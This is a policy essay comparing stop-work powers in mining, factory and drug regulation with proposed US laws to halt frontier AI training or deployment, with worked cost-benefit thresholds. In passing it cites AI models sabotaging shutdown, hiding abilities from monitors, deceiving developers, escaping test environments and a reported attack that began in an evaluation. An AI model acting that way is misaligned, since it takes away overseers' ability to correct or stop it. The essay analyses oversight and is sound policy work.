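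After that, each similar violation leads to another withdrawal order, until an inspection of the mine finds none. Unlike most stop orders, these depend on fault. They give operators a reason to be careful all the time, because a second lapse can halt production as well as bring a fine.

Section 104(c) lets people stay in the area if the operator or the inspector decides they are needed to get rid of the hazard. Public officials with duties in the area, qualified representatives of the miners who need to investigate, and consultants to any of these people may also enter. The same exemptions apply to imminent danger orders.

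An AI law would need a similar exemption. If an order banned all use of a model, the developer's own researchers couldn't run the tests that might show what was wrong with it. But the exemption would need firm limits, since running a dangerous model to study it can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

Section 107(b), in govinfo's *Title 30*, covers mine conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but that existing technology can't effectively remove. If there is also no reasonable assurance that continued mining will stay safe, the inspector must notify the operator but can't clear the area on this basis. The Secretary of Labor then investigates, holds a public hearing if any interested party requests one, and either cancels the notice or orders people out.

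This is probably the part of workplace law that best matches the worry that frontier AI developers are heading towards a danger they don't know how to control. Congress left the decision to a Cabinet member, after a hearing. One reason may be that the stop could last for years, because no known repair would end it. There is also more time to decide, because the danger isn't imminent yet.

### One conveyor under three laws

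Miners at the Federal No. 2 coal mine in West Virginia had been cleaning up spillage at an unguarded roller at the tail of a running conveyor, according to the legal website Ezel's summary in *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEVA 89-192*. Such a roller can catch a sleeve or a shovel and drag the worker in. To compare the three designs, suppose an inspector finds the same conveyor in a British factory, an American factory and an American mine, and each manager wants to keep it running.

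In the British factory, the inspector believes that somebody could lose an arm and serves an immediate prohibition notice on the company. The belt has to stop, but the rest of the factory can carry on. If the cleaning crew also lacks proper instructions, the inspector might add an improvement notice with a deadline. Once the company has fitted a guard and dealt with anything else in the prohibition notice, it can restart the belt.

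In the American factory, the inspector tells the manager and the workers that the danger is imminent and that he or she is recommending court action. A sensible manager then switches off the belt. If this one refuses, the inspector can post a notice but can't shut off the belt. It may keep running while the inspector reports to the department, its lawyers prepare a petition and a judge reads it. Even if everyone hurries, that could easily take longer than the rest of the shift.

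An inspector who finds an imminent danger in the mine must issue a withdrawal order. The inspector decides how far the danger extends, describes it in detail in a signed order and sends everyone out of that area except the people needed to fix it. Before the area can reopen, the inspector must be satisfied that both the danger and the "conditions or practices" behind it are gone, so the crew may have to fit a guard and also stop cleaning the belt while it runs.

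The Mine Safety and Health Administration issued two orders over the same conveyor roller, one for imminent danger and one under section 104(d) of the Mine Act for unwarrantable failure to comply with safety standards. The first got people away from the roller, and the second treated the operator as a repeat offender. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission held that the Act allowed both.

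### How often inspectors use these powers

HSE issued more than 4,400 notices in 2024/25, about 3,200 of them improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices, according to its annual report. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives the previous year's figures as about 5,200 improvement notices and 1,800 prohibition notices, so prohibition notices fell by about a third.

The total has since recovered slightly. HSE's newest annual report counts more than 4,800 notices, according to Bridges, who doesn't say how many were of each kind. If the mix stayed the same, about 1,300 were prohibition notices. These are HSE's own figures, so they would exclude notices from local authorities and the other regulators.

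MSHA issued 87,372 citations and orders in fiscal year 2025, according to the agency's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* counts 1,777 "elevated enforcement actions" that year, about 2% of the total, compared with 6,037 in 2010 and 7,766 in 1988. It doesn't define the term, which presumably covers withdrawal orders and perhaps other steps beyond an ordinary citation. MSHA (2021) also maintains a public list of every imminent danger order since July 2010, except those later vacated (cancelled).

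OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025. Its enforcement summary doesn't count imminent danger notices or restraining orders, so it doesn't show how often inspectors' warnings were enough and how often the government had to go to court. Those figures would be useful to anyone who wants to give courts the power to halt AI training.

British inspectors and American mine inspectors can stop work on the spot, but they mostly leave it running when they find something wrong. HSE served nearly three improvement notices for every prohibition notice in 2024/25, and the proportion of elevated actions in American mines was far smaller.

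### Why the designs differ

American suspicion of officials alone doesn't explain the court requirement, because Congress had already trusted mine inspectors with the power it denied to factory inspectors. The 1969 Coal Act let mine inspectors clear a mine because of an imminent danger. A year later, the same Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which left that decision to judges.

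The history of mining disasters is probably part of the reason. Mining accidents can kill many people at once, and they have often led to tougher enforcement. In 1978, the first year of the present Mine Act, 248 American miners died in accidents. After an explosion killed 29 coal miners at Upper Big Branch in April 2010, MSHA began a programme of special inspections. By the end of August 2014 it had carried out 810 of them and issued 1,189 orders, according to Claims Journal (2014). Accidents in factories and on building sites usually kill one or two people at a time, which puts less pressure on Congress.

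How thoroughly inspectors can cover workplaces also depends on the number of sites. The United States had 12,568 mines in 2025, and MSHA's inspectors spent an average of 41 hours on each. For coal mines the average was 224 hours. By contrast, OSHA had 736 federal inspectors in June 2025 for 11.6 million worksites, according to figures from the Labor Department's inspector general in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*. At its 2025 rate, OSHA would need more than 380 years to inspect every worksite once. State agencies' inspections shorten that interval, but most employers will rarely if ever see an inspector.

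An inspector who spends weeks at a coal mine learns how it normally runs. An OSHA inspector may know nothing about a factory before walking in, and could more easily mistake an unusual process for a dangerous one. That is a reason to have a judge check the decision to stop work, but not a decisive one, because British inspectors also cover a very wide range of workplaces and can still stop work themselves. Firms there get an independent check from a tribunal afterwards.

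Inspectors also come to visit sites for different reasons. The Mine Act authorizes them to enter any mine and requires an inspection of every surface mine at least twice a year. If an operator refuses entry, the Secretary can seek an injunction. British inspectors have wide powers to enter workplaces, take samples and question people. More than half of OSHA's inspections in 2025 were "unprogrammed", a category that includes visits after a complaint, an injury or a referral. Many of OSHA's visits therefore depend on someone reporting a problem.

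So few companies train the most capable AI models that a regulator could get to know each of them well. In this respect, frontier AI is much more like mining than general industry, which weakens one of the arguments for making inspectors go to court. But the power to clear a mine works because inspectors are regularly inside mines. An AI inspector with the same power but no right of entry would have to rely on developers and their employees to report the danger.

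## Powers to halt AI, in force and proposed

A mine inspector can order everyone out of a mine, but no US federal or EU official has a power written specifically to stop a training run. Existing powers apply mostly to finished models. Some proposals would go further. The most explicit is the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, which would let a Cabinet member suspend a model's development.

### What officials can do today

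The European Union has the existing law closest to a stop power. Article 93 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also request safety measures if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, which roughly means a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026.

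These powers apply only to models on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or goes into service, so the Commission couldn't use Article 93 to halt the training of a new model. It could keep the finished model off the European market, which might make the training run less attractive to fund.

The United States has no such statute, and developers can legally ignore the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. More recently, the White House's SI Force (SI presumably stands for superintelligence) gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors can find and report problems, but hiring them doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model.

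In practice the government seems to have more control than the executive order suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the licensing system in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which fits Conner's description of a de facto licensing system. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may well wait for informal approval before it releases a model. But a developer can train a model for months, and use it internally, before release comes up. Neither the voluntary scheme nor the auditing deadline lets an official interrupt that work, and June's export control applied only to finished models.

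### The proposals

Members of Congress wrote most of the proposals. Anthropic drafted one and pitched it to them privately. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, probably with changes.

| Proposal and version | Who decides | What an order could stop | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use and release | An imminent catastrophic risk |
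| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Use by outsiders and possibly internal use, but not training | A serious incident that has already happened |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | Release or use | A foreseeable, imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
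| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Secretary of Commerce | Release, with a separate emergency power to halt dangerous models | Unacceptable danger for release, and "serious and immediate danger" for an emergency order, in a sponsor's words |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Release | None, because release is illegal until the regulator approves it |

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

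Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with four cosponsors. Section 8 of the bill as introduced would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need that official's agreement.

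An order could cover all of a developer's work on a model or only a small part of it. The Secretary could restrict particular people, purposes or means of access, or allow an activity only while specified safeguards are in place. For example, a developer might have to stop letting a model run unsupervised experiments in the developer's laboratory, while customers could keep using the same model to summarize documents. This is the AI equivalent of a partial hold, and the Secretary would probably find it much easier to order than a complete shutdown.

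The trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, has more conditions than the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The harm has to come from one of these:

- the model gives help that isn't publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
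- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes the lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. If a person closely supervised a model throughout a devastating cyberattack, the second condition wouldn't apply. The Secretary would have to show that the model had provided a cyber weapon or that somebody had lost control of the model.

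Read literally, the definition of "imminent" covers any foreseeable and material catastrophic risk that is "present" today, even if the harm is years away. A judge might prefer the word's ordinary meaning, which would rule out stopping a model that is dangerous but not about to cause harm. Congress could settle this by stating whether the risk or the harm must be close.

The government would also hear about some dangers it had no power to stop. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, any theft of its weights, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The Secretary could act on such a report only if it pointed to a catastrophe. Section 8 would not cover a danger to ten people, although a British inspector can stop a machine that endangers one person.

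It is also not certain that section 8 covers a first training run, even though it uses the word "development". The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and counts only models that somebody has made available or used in commerce. A developer a third of the way through a run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. The government would reply that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, which would make little sense if orders had to wait for the run to finish. The government would probably win, but the dispute could take up weeks of a four-month run.

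The power would apply to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its size. Only the largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization. This is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on a model and had no revenue would be subject to emergency orders, but it wouldn't have to hire a verification organization, so the Secretary would have to learn of the danger some other way.

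Supporters see the verifiers as the bill's main strength. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers could keep up if they were accountable for the results.

### Provisional and final orders

The FRONTIER Act splits an emergency order into two stages so that the Secretary can act before the evidence is complete but can't rely on an initial judgment for long.

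A **provisional order** needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip both if the danger is too close. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't then issue another against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

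A **final order** needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in effect, and only after the developer has had a hearing or let the deadline to request one pass. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

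If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, in the middle of a training run, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it waited until the last day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would expire on 15 April, leaving five days to issue a final order. A final order dated 14 April would last until 13 July. By then the run would have been halted for about four and a half months, longer than a run at the bill's threshold would take on ten thousand chips.

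Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe a fix if there is one. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the imminent risk has gone. A developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

If the Secretary does nothing, the order therefore expires and the developer can resume, whereas a clinical hold stays in place until the regulator lifts it. To keep a model stopped for a year, the Secretary would have to make the finding four times. This is a sensible protection against an official who stops a model and then loses interest in it, but it is less suited to a danger that nobody knows how to remove. The bill allows orders when no fix is available, but the Mine Act's procedure for such dangers leads to an order with no fixed end date.

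Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed somebody else to, could also face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The prison term may matter more than the fines, because a company can pay its executives' fines for them.

### The only federal route

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July version the same way. Any action outside the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Congress could create a second route only with a law that expressly mentioned section 8.

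The attraction for developers is predictability. In June Anthropic had to withdraw two models because of an export rule, a type of law meant for other purposes. Under section 8, the company would have received a statement of the danger, a list of conditions for lifting the order and an expiry date.

But the clause depends on the government's reason for acting. Officials who fear that a model will soon help somebody kill thousands of people would have to use section 8, while those who fear a smaller harm, or want to keep a technology away from foreigners, could use any other law that allowed them to act. An administration that found section 8 inconvenient could understate its concern, and the developer would then have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

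The clause could also interfere with the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of the House introduced on the same day. If Congress passed both bills without a one-line amendment adding a reference to section 8, a developer could challenge any shutdown order that Homeland Security issued because of an imminent catastrophe.

### Reasons for the FRONTIER Act, and objections

Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, stressed that it singled out the handful of companies at the frontier. Section 8 serves both aims reasonably well, because its trigger is too high to affect most AI companies.

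The most common objection concerned state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill was narrower but would still have barred states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are the duties most likely to help officials learn that a model needs stopping. The bill might therefore have given federal officials an emergency power while depriving them of some of the information needed to use it, unless the federal reporting rules were at least as good as the state rules they replaced.

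After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted the bill to also include rules on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside the systems where its developer put it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could prevent some emergencies, while section 8 only covers the response to them.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws, which meets the main objection, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill does keep a power to block dangerous models.

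### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The July bill covers models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current market prices. It applies to companies that offer such models to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

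The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

1. a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
2. a model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
3. a model conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system; or
4. people lose control of a model.

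The bill's threshold is a fifth of the FRONTIER Act's for deaths and a tenth for damage, but the harm must already have happened. The other three kinds of incident don't require any harm, and they are probably the more useful part of the bill. If a model hides its abilities from a monitor, that is a warning, and the Secretary could order a shutdown without predicting what the model would do next. This is similar to the Mine Act's power to issue orders after an accident.

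The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. This exception is understandable, since developers test models partly by provoking them to misbehave, and they would run fewer tests if each success risked a shutdown. But the Hugging Face attack, which was still recent when the bill appeared, began in an internal evaluation. OpenAI could have argued that the exception applied, and the government would have had to respond that an attack on another company's systems is no longer a test.

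Under the bill, a company could have to shut down a model, stop it from producing outputs, or cut off some or all of its users. The bill probably also covers a large company's internal models, although it would not cover a developer that sells nothing to outsiders. It gives no power over training, so after a shutdown the developer could use the same chips to train a successor, even if the training method had made the first model dangerous.

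The bill sets no time limit for an order and no procedure for ending one, so the developer would depend on the Secretary to decide that the danger had passed. Besides the $20 million a day for defying an order, a company would owe up to $2 million a day if it lacked the technical means to shut its models down. The second penalty could apply before any emergency, when it is easiest to add a missing shutdown mechanism.

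### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards controlling how developers build models. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December.

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because they would work on site, the evaluators could give the Secretary something close to a mine inspector's knowledge of a mine. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would instead rely on independent verification organizations for this.

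The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop a model. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs could cap a training run's computing power before the run started. This is closer to the FDA limiting the dose in a trial than to an inspector halting a machine, and officials would not have to spot the dangerous moment during the run.

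The draft includes a separate power to order a halt in emergencies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs described it as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. She argued that no industry should police itself, and that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments. Maloy argued more mildly that companies should show they had done the necessary work before their systems went into wide use, and that Utah and other states should be free to set their own safeguards.

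Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills but see timing as its biggest problem. The emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could order a halt without most of the standards and testing that would help show when one was needed. A new FDA that could order holds but had no right to see applications would be in a similar position.

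Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep a model from being released until the government approved it, so the government wouldn't need to find an emergency. But a release licence leaves a developer free to train the model and use it internally while the application is pending, so approval comes too late to address what the model might do inside the company.

### Anthropic's draft

Politico published a confidential draft bill from Anthropic on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's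 controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

The draft doesn't give the department the power to issue a stop order. To stop the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court to grant an injunction, and the court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. OSHA is in much the same position when it finds a dangerous factory.

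Tech journalists and safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Some objected to a company proposing how many casualties the government must expect before it can intervene. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported the complaint that the draft would let tech firms dictate acceptable body counts.

Anthropic's figures also appear in the FRONTIER Act and echo those in California's SB 53. But SB 53 is a transparency law, so if its threshold is too high, a company publishes less about its risks. In a law that lets officials halt AI, the same threshold would leave them unable to act on a danger to 40 people. This objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's list of causes, however, is shorter than the Act's because it omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic benefits from a narrow list, which makes it badly placed to propose one.

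The court requirement and the treatment of the states seem more serious than the number. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, argued that this would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law. Bullock objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, few evaluators would find anything to report, so the 72-hour rule wouldn't help much.

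Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch has targeted. June's export control was an example of what Anthropic might fear. But an independent check can also come after the stop, as it does for British firms.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised changes after the criticism. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

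### California's recommendations

California published its own recommendations on 18 November, under Governor Gavin Newsom. They call for baseline safety standards set by the state, and the legislature would still have to turn them into law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups the recommendations with the federal proposals that would allow an emergency shutdown.

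A state power to halt AI could matter a good deal, because several leading developers are headquartered in California. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive-route clause wouldn't prevent such a power, since it binds only federal officials. Anthropic's draft, as leaked, would have prevented it.

Bureau of AI objects that lawmakers can authorize a shutdown in a single sentence without settling what evidence would justify one or whether anyone has tested the procedure. The criticism applies most strongly to California and to the SAFE AI Act's trigger, "serious and immediate danger". The FRONTIER Act at least defines its trigger, but an official would still have to decide whether a test result on a half-trained model amounted to a risk of 50 deaths.

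## How much evidence a stop should need

Before ordering a stop, an official has to judge how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it could happen. The law also has to settle whether the official must show that the activity is dangerous or the firm must show that it is safe enough. These are the four parts of an evidentiary threshold, and a law can be strict about one and lenient about another.

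### The four parts compared

| Trigger | How likely | How bad | How soon | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold, risk ground | "Significant" risk, no figure | Illness or injury, even to one person | No test | The FDA |
| Clinical hold, missing information | No finding needed | No finding needed | No test | The sponsor, in effect |
| British prohibition notice | A risk, in the inspector's opinion | Serious injury to one person | No test | The inspector |
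| US mine order for imminent danger | Reasonably likely | Death or serious injury of one person | Before anyone can fix the hazard | The inspector |
| FRONTIER Act | Foreseeable and material | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Present or impending | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has happened | 10 deaths or $100 million for one kind of incident, no minimum for the others | Already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security |
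| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable | About the same as the FRONTIER Act | Imminent | The Commerce Department, to a judge |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | Danger, no figure | "Serious" | "Immediate" | Secretary of Commerce |

The MONITOR Act isn't in the table because it has no trigger. Under the act, the developer would always have to make the case for release.

None of the triggers based on predicted harm gives a figure for how likely that harm must be. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) avoids the problem by basing emergency orders on what has already happened. It does tell the Secretary to consider requiring firms to be able to respond in stages, for instance by slowing a model down, when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Such evidence alone wouldn't allow an emergency order.

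The older laws and the AI bills differ most on how severe the harm must be. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act could defend its high bar by arguing that halting a training run costs far more than halting a conveyor, so more should be at stake before an order is issued. That is a fair point, but it means the threshold should depend on what each order would cost, and none of these triggers takes that cost into account.

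### Weighing the harm against the cost

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Stop the activity if

p × r × L > C

where

- p is the chance that the harm happens during the order if nobody stops the activity,
- r is the share of the harm that the order would prevent,
- L is the loss if the harm happens, and
- C is the cost of stopping.

Take an invented case. An order halts a training run on 100,000 chips for 45 days, the longest that a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act. If an hour of each chip is worth $3, the idle chips cost 100,000 × $3 × 24 × 45, or $324 million. Suppose the order would prevent 80% of the harm, so r is 0.8. The rule then gives these thresholds:

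| Possible loss | Stop if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | about 41% |
| $10 billion | about 4% |
| $100 billion | about 0.4% |

A 41% chance would be hard to establish by examining a half-trained model, and 0.4% is so small that two competent experts could easily disagree about whether the real figure was above or below it. Officials who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to order a stop if one of them has a bigger catastrophe in mind.

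L also has to include a dollar value for deaths, which many people dislike. US agencies usually value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, 50 deaths come to $500 million, and the 45-day halt would be worth its cost only if the chance of harm exceeded 81%. So the FRONTIER Act's severity threshold isn't obviously too high for a complete halt of a large run.

That threshold is much too high for a cheap order. Suppose that cutting off a model's internet access for a week would cost the developer $1 million and would prevent half of a possible $100 million loss. Under the rule, this order is justified if the chance of harm is above 2%. The FRONTIER Act would allow this kind of narrow restriction, but only if the danger is as large as the Act requires for a complete halt. A lower threshold for partial orders than for complete halts would be better.

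The FRONTIER Act already contains something like the rule in its standard for developers' precautions. Under the definitions in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, private verifiers would judge those precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk includes no such comparison.

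#### What the cost leaves out

The $324 million covers only idle chips. It leaves out whatever the public loses by getting a better model later, including any medical research the model would have sped up. It also leaves out the developer's lost sales if a competitor releases first, which is probably the cost developers fear most. If the competitor is less careful, the stop could increase the danger.

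Other corrections make a stop easier to justify. A developer that can use the chips for other work during the stop loses less than the chips' full price. A stop also gives everyone time to investigate, and what they learn may help with the next model as well as this one.

If a model might end civilization, L is so large that the rule calls for stopping it at almost any probability above zero. Some people will accept that result, while others will conclude that the rule can justify anything. Either way, the decision would depend on a tiny p that nobody can measure. A law could limit this problem by requiring specific evidence, such as an incident or a test result, before an official may rely on a very large loss.

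### Dangers that build slowly

As written, the rule counts only harm that would happen while the order is in force. This is a kind of imminence test, and it gives the wrong answer when the danger comes later.

Suppose a training run has no chance of causing harm this year, but the resulting model has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss in two years. Stopping now for 45 days to fix the training method would prevent half of that loss. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $2.5 billion, nearly eight times the cost of the idle chips. But p is zero for the 45 days of the order, so under the rule the run would continue. The rule should instead define p as the chance of any harm that the order could still prevent, whenever that harm would occur.

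An official who has to show that harm is close can't make this correction. Each month the official reviews the run and finds no imminent harm. By the time harm is close, the developer may have released the weights for anyone to download. An order to the developer would then prevent very little, so r would be almost zero even though the chance of harm had risen.

The FDA can impose a clinical hold without showing that harm is imminent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the immediacy of the risk affects only whether the FDA must try to talk to the sponsor first.

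This seems a better use of imminence than the AI bills make. An official who has time should have to hear the developer first, but having time isn't a reason to let the danger grow. The FRONTIER Act uses imminence both to excuse the Secretary from giving notice and as a condition for any order, though how strict that condition is depends on how judges read "present".

The best argument for an imminence test is that forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. An official who may act on a danger two years away can come up with a frightening scenario for almost any model, and the developer can't easily disprove it. There is also usually time to deal with slow dangers through ordinary rules. But Congress hasn't passed those rules for AI yet, so an emergency power limited to imminent harm would leave slow dangers to developers' voluntary promises.

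A compromise would be to borrow the mining definition, under which harm is imminent if it is expected before the fault can be repaired. If a developer would need six months to correct a fault in how it trains its models, harm expected in four months would count as imminent. An official could then act earlier on faults that take longer to fix.

### Stopping because nobody knows

To apply the rule, an official needs a value for p, but often can't estimate one because the developer has the evidence. The FDA deals with this by treating missing information as sufficient grounds for a hold. An AI law could likewise require a developer that can't produce certain test results to stop until it can.

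The case for this is stronger in AI than it looks from published reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had at least seen that evidence, whereas an official with no right to see it would have to prove a danger from what was left.

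A short stop can also be a cheap way to find out whether a longer one is justified. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips and a possible loss of $10 billion, the official might think p is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, with only the developer able to find out which. The average is about 5%, just over the 4% at which the 45-day halt is worth its cost. But if the developer could settle the question in a week, the official could stop the run for that week, at a cost of $50 million, and extend the stop to 45 days only if p turned out to be 10%. On average this would cost about $187 million, instead of $324 million for the full halt, and would prevent almost as much harm.

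One objection is that the week-long stop might never end. Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, so an official who was nervous or disliked the company could always ask for one more test. The FDA's record gives this worry some support. About half of the new applications it put on hold in 2013 were still on hold a year later, even though the FDA knows fairly well what a complete application looks like, having seen thousands of them.

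So a missing-information ground for stopping AI training would need limits that the FDA's version lacks. One is a list, written in advance, of what a developer must know. The law could also end the stop 30 days after the developer answers everything on the list, unless the official finds an actual danger. The 30 days should start only when the answers arrive, or a developer could wait out the order by saying nothing. The official could still dispute whether an answer was complete, but a tribunal can decide that much more easily than whether a model is safe.

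### Deciding in advance when to stop

Researchers who run drug trials often write the stopping rules before a trial starts, so that they don't have to argue about evidence in the middle of it. In a common plan for early cancer trials, three patients get a dose. If none of them has a severe reaction, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three has a severe reaction. If two patients have severe reactions at any dose, the researchers don't go higher.

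This simple rule can err in both directions. If a dose would cause severe reactions in half of patients, the trial would still move to a higher one about 17% of the time. If it would cause them in only a tenth of patients, the rule would needlessly block the increase about 9% of the time. But researchers can calculate these error rates before the trial and decide whether they are acceptable, which they can't do if the standard is set after the results are seen.

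Large trials often have an independent monitoring board as well, with doctors and statisticians who have no stake in the drug. The board reviews the results so far at planned times, usually while the sponsor and the trial's doctors still don't know which patients got the drug. It then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor normally makes the final decision, but ignoring the board would be hard to explain to the FDA.

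The plan also has to specify how many times the data will be tested. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% standard has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. Five tests as the data accumulate, each at that standard, raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. Statisticians therefore set a stricter standard for each test when they plan several. A regulator who tested an AI model at every checkpoint would have the same problem, and a long training run can have many checkpoints.

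AI developers also set thresholds in advance, but theirs are much harder to apply than those in drug trials. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone can count two severe reactions among six patients, but deciding whether AI has sped up a company's research by a given amount takes judgment, and here Anthropic and METR judged differently.

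Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. An update can be reasonable, since nobody knew a few years ago what to measure. But a drug company that changed its stopping rule mid-trial would need a very good explanation.

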